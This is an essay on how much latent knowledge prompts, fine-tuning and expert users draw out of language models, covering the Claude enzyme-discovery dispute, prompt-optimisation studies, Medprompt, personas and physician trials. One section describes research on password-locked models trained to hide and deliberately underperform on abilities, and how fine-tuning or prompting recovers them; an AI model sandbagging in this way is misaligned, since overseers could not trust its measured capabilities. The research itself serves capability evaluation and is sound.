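On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude agents (copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) to search DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of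 new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short repeating pieces of DNA next to an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART, and its function is still unknown.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same system for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which first appeared in The New York Times, he had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, which his group calls jumbotrons. He had also shared an unpublished analysis of the 2022 experiment that the agents later used as evidence.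 Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

The finding could have come about in at least four ways:

- Claude was trained on Mestre's material. Anthropic denies this, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used his work. Mestre told elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that he had no proof and thought this the less likely of his two explanations.
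- Anthropic's scientists already knew of the system and steered the agents towards it, which is Mestre's other explanation. He has offered no proof of this either.
- Claude learned part of the finding from public text. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent in 2023 that covered the enzymes, and patent applications normally become public after 18 months. Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only the discovery of the repeats beside it. Mestre says his group found those more than a year ago.
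- The agents worked it out from the databases. The DNA sequences and the data from the 2022 experiment were available to anyone who looked, and Mestre himself says that "everyone in the field is doing more or less the same things".

The finding would count as elicitation under the first explanation, because training would have stored it in the weights. The expertise would still be Mestre's, since the definition covers only where knowledge is held, not who gets credit for it. Under the second explanation the finding would be largely instruction, and under the fourth it would be a new inference, made with research skills that Claude already had.

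The instructions matter a great deal because identifying one gene among 200,000 takes only about 18 bits of information. A hint to look in jumbo phages, the unusually large viruses in which Mestre found his enzymes, could have supplied many of those bits. The Irish Times notes that Anthropic gave the agents five example enzymes and did not describe its precise prompts. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic asked the agents for "interesting new examples", which would have given them little information if that was the whole instruction.

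Publishing the prompts, the five examples and the agents' logs would largely settle whether anyone steered the agents. Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group uploaded its analysis would test the first explanation. If that model also found the repeats, it could not have learned them from his chats. Failing to find them would be weaker evidence, since an older model may be worse at this kind of work.

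The other dispute, over whether GPT-5 had solved open mathematical problems, has a clearer answer. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which of them are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He deleted the post after Bloom called it a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained solutions.

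Mathematicians had already published the proofs, and GPT-5 found them. That skill has some value, because a paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős or using his wording, and a keyword search will then miss it. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had publicised the results, defended them by arguing that searching the literature is hard. The search results don't show whether GPT-5 had also stored any of the proofs. A fair test would be to ask it for them with web search switched off.

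### Prompts that learn the answers

Researchers who use software to search for better prompts face a version of the same problem. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on LAMA, a benchmark with up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth or manufacturer. With prompts written by people, such as "Dante was born in" followed by a blank, BERT got 31.1% of the facts right.

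Earlier researchers had treated such scores as a lower bound on what a model has stored, since a better prompt might bring out more. They used other facts of the same kind to search for better prompts automatically. AutoPrompt looks for words that raise BERT's score on those facts, and it reached 42.2% on LAMA. OptiPrompt, by Zhong and colleagues, replaces the words with vectors that training can adjust freely while BERT's weights stay fixed, and it reached 48.6%.

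The prompts could have done more than help BERT recall facts, even though the facts used for training did not overlap with the test, because facts of the same kind share patterns. A simple word-counting classifier that learned from the training facts alone got 24.6% of LAMA right. It had learned, for example, that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala, and that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

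To test whether prompts exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues optimised them for a network with BERT's structure but random weights. Although this network had stored nothing, OptiPrompt still got some facts right, mostly with prompts that made the network give the most common answer every time. AutoPrompt got nothing right with the random network, but it found similar prompts for the real BERT. One of them, a jumble that included "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person whose position the benchmark tested.

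They then split LAMA into easy facts, which the word-counting classifier or a BERT with some or all of its weights randomised could learn to predict from the training facts, and hard facts, which none of them could:

| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt scored 34 points higher than the human prompts on easy facts and about 9 points higher on hard ones. When each group is weighted by its number of facts, the hard facts account for only about a third of the total gain. That third is the better estimate of how much knowledge OptiPrompt drew out of the model, although Zhong and colleagues warn that some hard facts may also be predictable in ways their controls missed.

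People who refine a prompt by trial and error have far less room to put knowledge into it by accident. Someone who tries 16 wordings and keeps the one that scores best on known answers adds at most 4 bits of information about those answers by choosing it. The greater risk is that an expert who corrects a prompt after each bad answer will write the right answers into it.

### Models with a known hidden ability

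Nobody knows in advance how well an ordinary model would perform with a perfect prompt. To get a known target, researchers have trained models to perform a task at full strength only when the prompt contains a password. Otherwise the model does the task badly, typically by imitating a much weaker one. The researchers can then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the result with the model's score when given the password.

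*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tried fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the locked abilities, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones, also often worked, though less reliably. It requires someone who can judge the answers, even if they couldn't write them.

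Users of a commercial model can usually only prompt it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompting could recover hidden abilities from ordinary password-locked models and from a tougher kind, whose training disrupts the internal states that lead to the hidden ability. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds, but activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal states, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the tougher models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

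The split between multiple-choice questions and code matters for expertise, since most professional work is more like writing code than choosing among four options. The result also confirms that a model can have an ability even when every prompt fails to bring it out, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models. These locks are artificial, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that natural failures of elicitation might differ. A lock added in one training step may be easier to remove than a habit formed over all of post-training, or it may be harder, since the tougher models were built to resist unlocking.

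### How much has to be added

Another approach measures how much a model has to change before it does the task. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fine-tuned models but trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands.

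If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is about as much space as two sentences of plain text, too little to contain a substantial skill, so most of that improvement must have come from what the model had already learned. The 95% figure is less clear-cut because 10,000 parameters can hold up to 20,000 bytes, enough for several pages of instructions. Training probably uses only a small part of that space, but the parameter count alone is not enough to prove it.

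Donoway and colleagues measure the information itself. During fine-tuning, a model predicts the answer to each new example before learning from it. A surprising answer costs many bits and an expected one costs few. Their measure, excess description length, adds up these costs and subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i when it first appears in training, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new ones. Suppose two models both start at 6 bits per example and end at 1 bit after 100 examples. The first drops to 1 bit right after the first example, so its total is 6 + 99 = 105 bits and its EDL is 105 − 100 = 5 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 3.5 bits, so its total is 350 bits and its EDL is 250. Both models have the same loss before and after training,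 but one example was enough to bring out something the first model could already do, while the second had to learn it over the course of training.

*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families and to tasks including arithmetic, science questions and reading comprehension. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example was sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

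The measure has limitations. Donoway and colleagues show that learning an answer format produces an early burst of information unrelated to ability, and they advise scoring only the answer itself. Knowledge that applies to few test questions adds little to the total, however valuable. This is a problem for measuring expertise, much of which concerns rare cases. EDL also describes learning through training, so it cannot be calculated from a prompt.

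### Does post-training add expertise?

Assistants go through far more post-training than any of these experiments used, and researchers disagree about what it adds. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. As evidence, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen conversations, without reinforcement learning. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

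The comparison shows that a capable base model needs little fine-tuning to become a passable assistant. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because judges choosing between two answers may prefer a confident, well-organised one without checking its facts, and the hypothesis says that style is what fine-tuning changes. The 1,000 conversations also contained about 750,000 tokens, as much text as several novels.

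*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra et al., 2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. A handful of examples was enough to change a model's style, but accuracy in maths and on questions that combine several facts kept improving with more examples. That counts against the idea that post-training only changes style. It doesn't show that the additional examples taught the model something new, since some abilities may just take more examples to elicit. An EDL measurement could help distinguish teaching from elicitation.

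The evidence is more direct for facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it had already learned and facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly, and as it eventually learned them, it began to give more wrong answers about other things it had learned before. So post-training can add facts, but it is a poor way to add them.

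The dispute about reasoning models centres on reinforcement learning with automatic checks of the final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts, often over a hundred.

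An invented pair of problems shows how both can be true. A base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second:

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 93% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to use reasoning that the base model could already produce, and that it can also narrow the range of reasoning the model uses. In the terms used earlier, raising a solution's probability from 2% to near certainty takes under 6 bits. They found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, could extend the range of problems the model could solve.

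One reply is that guessing inflates pass@k here too. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. The trained model then kept its lead on AIME problems even with many attempts. But lucky guessing can't fully explain the pattern, because Yue and colleagues also saw it on programming tasks, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

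Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weak, which fits the idea that there was more left to teach. As with the missing answers in *Inside-Out*, the base model may have been able to produce these solutions, but only very rarely. Singling out a solution that rare would take so many bits that calling it latent would make the word meaningless.

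In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters. The model then knew each function but could not combine them. They next used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had not practised together, and to handle longer chains than any in its training.

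Professional skill probably depends on combining facts in this way. A doctor who knows each of a patient's drugs still has to work out what they do together. If training can add the ability to combine stored facts, a model that fails at such a task may have all the relevant facts but lack the expertise. A prompt that guides it through combining them would then supply the steps it was missing.

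## Which prompting techniques raise accuracy

The earliest attempts to get more knowledge out of a model by prompting changed only the wording of the prompt. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced the LAMA benchmark, used one hand-written fill-in-the-blank sentence for each kind of fact. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) argued that the wording of that sentence might cause a wrong answer. A model might fail to complete "Obama is a ___ by profession" but succeed with "Obama worked as a ___".

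They generated other sentences in two ways. One collected the words that link the two names in Wikipedia sentences, and the other translated a sentence into German and back to get paraphrases. They then kept the wordings that worked best on a separate set of facts of the same kind. Some changes made a large difference to BERT's accuracy:

| Hand-written sentence | Better sentence | Gain in percentage points |
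|---|---|---|
| x is affiliated with the y religion | x who converted to y | 60.0 |
| x plays in y position | x plays at y position | 23.2 |
| x is a subclass of y | x is a type of y | 22.7 |
| x is represented by music label y | x recorded for y | 17.2 |

Jiang and colleagues noticed that the largest gains came from replacing complicated grammar or less common words. But across all 41 kinds of fact, the best single wording raised accuracy only from 31.1% to 34.1%. Combining the predictions from several wordings raised it to 39.6%, probably because different facts appeared in different contexts in BERT's training text.

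Even the 3-point gain may not reflect better recall, because one answer is very common for some kinds of fact. For example, more than half of the people in the native-language questions speak French. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, the best single wording and the hand-written sentences both scored 22.8%, while the combined wordings scored 26.6%.

Newer models seem less sensitive to wording on clear factual questions, since rephrasing made no significant difference on WikiProfile. Rephrasing can still make a difference on other tasks. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that the average effect of paraphrasing prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranged from a loss of 7.1% to a gain of 30.4% on question answering, depending on the kind of paraphrase. On some classification tasks, most kinds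 had no effect.

This makes rewording hard to use as a technique. Jiang and colleagues could pick the best wording because they had hundreds of facts with known answers on which to test the alternatives. Someone with a single question and no answer key can't tell which of two replies came from the better wording.

### "Let's think step by step"

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) added "Let's think step by step" after a question, where the model's answer would normally begin. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers gave it the question and reasoning again, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the result.

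Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so this is one of the clearest cases of a prompt eliciting an ability the model already had. Writing out the steps helps the model in the same way as thinking.

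Asking for reasoning mattered more than the exact wording. Kojima and colleagues tried adding 16 different phrases to prompts on MultiArith. The nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%, while the seven misleading or irrelevant ones, such as "Abrakadabra!", scored below 19%. "Let's think like a detective step by step" scored 70.3%, so giving the model a role did not improve on a plain request for reasoning.

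Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 64.6% when the model wrote out its steps. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model correctly chose "child's room" when it answered directly. When it reasoned in steps, it wrote that a child's room is in a house and chose "house".

Some apparent gains from step-by-step prompting came from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the direct prompt's accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.3% when the researchers ended it with the simpler words "The answer is", nearly matching the step-by-step prompt's 54.8%. The same change made little difference on MultiArith, where the gain from step-by-step prompting was real.

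Worked examples helped most when they included the reasoning. Eight examples with only the answers raised text-davinci-002 to 33.8% on MultiArith, and eight with written-out steps raised it to 93.0%. The examples also had to suit the task. With reasoning examples taken from CommonsenseQA, the model scored only 27.0% on MultiArith. Those examples helped more on a maths test with multiple-choice answers, apparently because CommonsenseQA is also multiple-choice.

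### Medprompt and its parts

In 2023 many researchers expected that a general model would need specialist training, or prompts written by specialists, to do well in medicine. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, challenged this with Medprompt, a procedure for getting better answers from GPT-4. They developed it on medical exams, mainly MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Medprompt has three parts:

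1. **Reasoning.** GPT-4 writes step-by-step reasoning for a bank of practice questions. The software discards the reasoning if it leads to the wrong answer. The rest serves as examples that show GPT-4 how to reason through a new question. This added 3.4 percentage points on MedQA.
2. **Similar examples.** For each new question, the software finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning and answers. Nori and colleagues credit worked examples with 2.2 points.
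3. **Voting.** GPT-4 answers the question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins. Shuffling counteracts any preference for an option because of its position. This added another 2.2 points.

The complete Medprompt procedure scored 90.2%, compared with 81.4% for GPT-4 with five fixed examples. Nori and colleagues warn that the contribution of each part depends on the order in which they added the parts. They set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end to check whether they had fitted the procedure to the test questions. Medprompt did slightly better on the questions they had set aside than on the rest.

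A simplified calculation shows what voting can do. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The right answer then wins a vote of five about 68% of the time:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If a model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, voting lowers the chance of selecting it to 32%. So voting makes a model give its most common answer more consistently, and cannot bring out a fact when the model usually answers with a misconception.

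The similar examples are less clearly elicitation, since a practice question about the same disease may supply the fact that the new question needs.

Nori and colleagues' work on Medprompt offers evidence on whether experts write better prompts. They compared GPT-4's reasoning examples with ones that clinicians had written for Google's Med-PaLM 2. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the clinicians' examples and 86.9% with its own, a difference of about 40 questions. GPT-4's examples were longer and broke the reasoning into smaller steps. For a question about a runner's rib pain, the clinicians noted only which muscle attaches to the relevant ribs, while GPT-4 also explained how the ribs move and why the other obvious muscle was not an option.

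This is a poor result for expert-written examples, but the clinicians had written theirs for a different model and had no chance to revise them for GPT-4. Medprompt also depends on experts, even though no clinician wrote its prompts. It filtered out bad reasoning using the correct answers to its practice questions, and people with medical knowledge had written those answers.

None of Medprompt's three parts is specific to medicine. It improved on a plain prompt by an average of 7.3 points on eight other tests, covering subjects such as law, accounting, philosophy and nursing, compared with 7.1 points on the medical tests.

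### The same techniques on a reasoning model

A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. With a plain prompt it scored 96.0% on MedQA, well above GPT-4 with Medprompt. It also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from a Japanese medical licensing exam held after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. GPT-4 with Medprompt did better in one category, a test of clinical knowledge, scoring 95.8% against 93.6% for o1-preview.

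The higher scores reflect a different model as well as built-in thinking, so they do not measure the effect of thinking alone. Nori and colleagues got more informative results by applying the parts of Medprompt to o1-preview itself. Voting still raised accuracy on every benchmark. Worked examples were neutral or harmful on average, and including five in the prompt significantly lowered the MedQA score. Describing the task in more detail helped slightly.

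Asking the model to think longer also helped. One prompt said that the user faced an emergency and needed an answer as fast as possible. Another told the model to take all the time it needed and said that the user would be "very sad" about a quick wrong answer. The second prompt produced much longer thinking and generally higher accuracy. o1 reasoned step by step without being told to, and OpenAI had advised against telling it to, but the amount of reasoning still depended partly on the prompt.

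With the plain prompt at 96%, any technique could add at most four points. The true limit is probably lower, because some MedQA questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Each four-point gain also raised the cost of running all of MedQA about tenfold, from roughly $5 for 88% accuracy with GPT-4o and worked examples, to $50 for 92% with GPT-4o and Medprompt, to $500 for 96% with o1-preview and voting.

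### Asking newer models for steps

Later measurements suggest that step-by-step prompts now help some models a lot and others hardly at all. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested the technique on several benchmarks and pooled the results across models. The largest gain was 2.78%, which was not statistically significant. Pooling could hide a benefit for some models, but an effect as large as the original one on MultiArith would probably still have shown up.

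*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) compared direct and step-by-step prompts on difficult clinical inferences. With step-by-step prompts, accuracy fell by half a percentage point for OpenAI's o3 and did not change for Gemini 2.5. Both are reasoning models, which can work through a problem step by step without being told to, so a small effect is expected. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, gained 7.8 points. Two results don't fit this pattern, since GPT-4o gained nothing and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, gained 5 points. With only 40 test items, differences of this size may be chance. The written reasoning often only justified an answer the model seemed to have already reached.

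Prompting a model to reason can also lower accuracy. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points at the same level. At the highest level, most of the models with public weights lost 14 to 27 points. Much of that loss came from invalid answers and had little to do with spatial reasoning. The models had to answer in a strict data format, and the added reasoning often used up the available space or broke the format. Mistral-7B's share of valid answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

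Step-by-step prompts can still help small models without built-in thinking. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found that these prompts raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 69% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

They also reached 85% and 86% without the long reasoning, by changing one internal state of each model just before it started to answer. They built a separate change for each question, using states sorted by whether they led to the correct answer. The change may therefore have carried some information about the answer, and a user who doesn't know the answer could not construct such a change. For this reason, the scores don't necessarily show that even the step-by-step prompt leaves much of the models' ability hidden.

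"Let's think step by step" is now mostly redundant for a model that already thinks. A setting or request that makes it think longer is more likely to help.

### Expert personas

An expert persona is an instruction such as "You are an expert in biology". It is easy to write and seems like a direct way to bring out expertise that a model might otherwise not show.

Giving a model a persona does little to improve its accuracy on short factual questions. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions. They found that adding personas to system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, did not improve accuracy compared with no persona.

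Personas do change the answers, though. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and 30 paraphrases of the instruction that the model is a helpful assistant. The results varied more between personas than between paraphrases for every model and dataset.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, then asked whether the changes make sense. An expert persona should do no harm in its own field, and an irrelevant detail should make no difference. They tested nine models with public weights on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in total, and measured:

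advantage = accuracy with the persona − accuracy without it

Some of the personas were general, such as "expert in history". A language model wrote others to fit each question at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history and in Minoan civilization. Depending on the model and the type of persona, the personas either helped or made no statistically significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, and many of these tasks showed no detectable effect. Llama-3.1-70B gave the best results with question-specific personas, which never did significant harm and helped in 37% of tasks at the middle level of detail. With the most detailed personas, Gemma-2-27B did worse in 22% of tasks and better in half as many.

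Irrelevant details were more harmful. The researchers told each model its name was, for example, Gustavo or Yumi, or its favourite colour was green. For each task they recorded the worst result among twelve names or six colours. Accuracy dropped by almost 30 percentage points in the most extreme case, and bigger models were no more robust. Picking the worst of twelve results exaggerates the typical effect, since one of them will often be low by chance. But a separate analysis of all the results found that names and colours significantly lowered accuracy on average.

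In the same analysis, the claimed expertise mattered little. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one, or from a related field to the right one, raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Making the persona more specialised raised it by 0.8 points per level. General personas such as "expert in history", the kind most people would write, had no significant effect.

The small gain from specialised personas may come mostly from naming the topic, not from the claim of expertise. A prompt that calls the model an expert in Minoan civilization also indicates what the question is about. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test prompts that gave the topic without the persona, which would show which part helped.

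### Open-ended answers

A persona might matter more when an answer can run to several paragraphs. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Some asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, and others for explanations, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. In the table, "matched role" means that software chose the most suitable of 38 detailed expert prompts for each question:

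| Score | No persona | General expert | Matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six scores | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The matched role and no persona have almost the same average score because the role made answers deeper but less clear. The role scored slightly higher than no persona on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests for explanations (4.32 against 4.44). It had a small overall advantage in medicine and psychology.

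The depth score is weak evidence of more expertise. The role prompts encouraged professional terminology, and the answers were longer, with more caveats. A language model judge may mistake these features for depth, since such judges tend to favour long answers. The judge also scored accuracy without an answer key. Specialists might have ranked the answers differently, and a stronger model than GPT-4o mini might respond differently to the prompts.

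Still, the pattern is plausible because a persona adds very little information. The question about chest pain is already clearly about the heart, so "You are a cardiologist" hardly narrows the subject. The phrase is also weak evidence that a specialist wrote the text, because cardiologists rarely begin by stating their profession. It does specify a role, and the model can change its tone, its vocabulary and which points it mentions to fit.

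A persona can bring out latent expertise by changing which facts the model includes in its answer, even if it adds no facts. A model may have stored dozens of facts about chest pain but have room for only ten in its answer. A persona might make the model include a warning sign that it would otherwise have left out. A one-word answer doesn't involve this kind of selection, which may be why personas help so little on factual benchmarks.

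### What an expert could add instead

Mollick's claim that experts prompt better does not depend on phrases like these. Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her landlord can evict her. A housing lawyer writing the prompt for her would probably add:

- **The relevant particulars**, such as where she lives, the date of the notice, and whether the landlord accepted rent after sending it.
- **The right question**, which might be whether the notice is valid rather than whether she can be evicted.
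- **A standard for a good answer**, for example that it must name the law it relies on, give the deadline for a reply, and point out which missing facts could change the conclusion.

None of the experiments described above isolates any of these, because their questions already contain most of what an expert would contribute. The MedQA question writers decided which symptoms to mention, what to ask and which four answers to offer, and every prompt in the comparison benefited from those decisions. Small effects from personas and other phrases on such tests are therefore weak evidence against Mollick's claim.

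A few results come close. The question-specific personas in *Principled Personas* named the topic, which is part of asking the right question, and helped slightly. The more detailed task description for o1-preview stated what the exam tests and also helped slightly, but there is little to say about what makes a good answer on a multiple-choice test. Medprompt applied a strict standard by discarding reasoning that led to wrong answers, but Nori and colleagues' breakdown of the gains does not show how much that filter contributed.

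A direct test could have both lawyers and tenants write prompts for the same real cases. Researchers would then swap one element at a time, for example by adding the lawyer's particulars to the tenant's question, and have other lawyers score the answers without seeing the prompts. Three elements with two sources each make eight combinations per case.

The result would affect how widely people can share expertise. If most of the benefit came from the particulars, a good intake form could collect them from any tenant. A standard would be just as easy to reuse, because one lawyer could write it for many similar cases. The right question is harder to share, because someone has to recognise what is at issue in each new case.

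## Whether experts get more out of a model than other users

A lawyer who writes a good prompt still has to read the answer, decide how much of it to believe, and act on it. Several trials have measured these steps together by giving people and models the same tasks. In many of these trials, people who used a model scored lower than the model did alone.

The user gap is the size of that shortfall:

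user gap = model's score alone − score of people using the model

It differs from uplift, which is how much the model helps:

uplift = score of people using the model − score of people without it

Suppose a model scores 90 alone, people using it score 70, and people without it score 60. The uplift is 10 points and the user gap is 20. The people using the model would have scored higher by submitting its answers unchanged. The gap can be negative if people add something the model lacks.

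Even when the model was tested "alone" in these trials, researchers described the task and wrote the prompt, often with help from specialists. A user gap therefore partly reflects the difference between the participants and the experts who prepared the model's input.

### Physicians with a complete case

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six diagnostic cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps.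 The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

Users' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an uplift of about 2 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, about 16 points higher than users working with it. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from −4 to 8 points, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit or a small harm.

GPT-4's 92% score is uncertain because it comes from only 18 answers, three for each of six cases. Goh and colleagues compared it statistically only with the physicians who had no model, and estimated a lead of 16 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. They had also refined GPT-4's prompt over several rounds, while the physicians got no training in prompting and 28% of them had used the chatbot once or never. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the findings in each case, so GPT-4 did not have to do this large part of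 diagnosis.

Experience with the chatbot may have helped a little. Physicians who used it more than once a month scored an estimated 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while those who used it less scored half a point lower. The interval for the frequent users runs from −7 to 16 points, so their gain could easily be chance. Seniority made no clear difference either. GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 0.5 points for attending physicians, who have finished their training, and 3 points for residents, who have not.

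Many of the same researchers ran another trial at about the same time and found almost no user gap. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases that mainly asked what to do for a patient. In one, a lung nodule had turned up by chance, and the right course can depend on whether the patient wants an invasive procedure and is likely to come back for another scan. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The adjusted uplift was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). The scores are low because the rubrics listed every point that a panel of experts considered reasonable, so they don't indicate poor care.

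The rubrics may also explain why the gap disappeared. They gave credit for each good point and took nothing off for bad ones, so a physician could raise her score by adding GPT-4's suggestions to her answer. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers alone might have produced the gain. In the diagnostic trial, a physician could name only three diagnoses and had to settle on one, so a long list from GPT-4 was less useful. The physicians who used GPT-4 on the management cases also spent about two minutes longer on each, and the extra thought may account for some of the benefit.

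*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the six diagnostic cases but no longer left the prompting of GPT-4 to the physicians. The model had standing instructions to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's, set out where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. A member of the team also showed the participants how to paste in the whole case. In one group, the model gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians answered unaided, pasted in their answers along with the case, and could then revise them.

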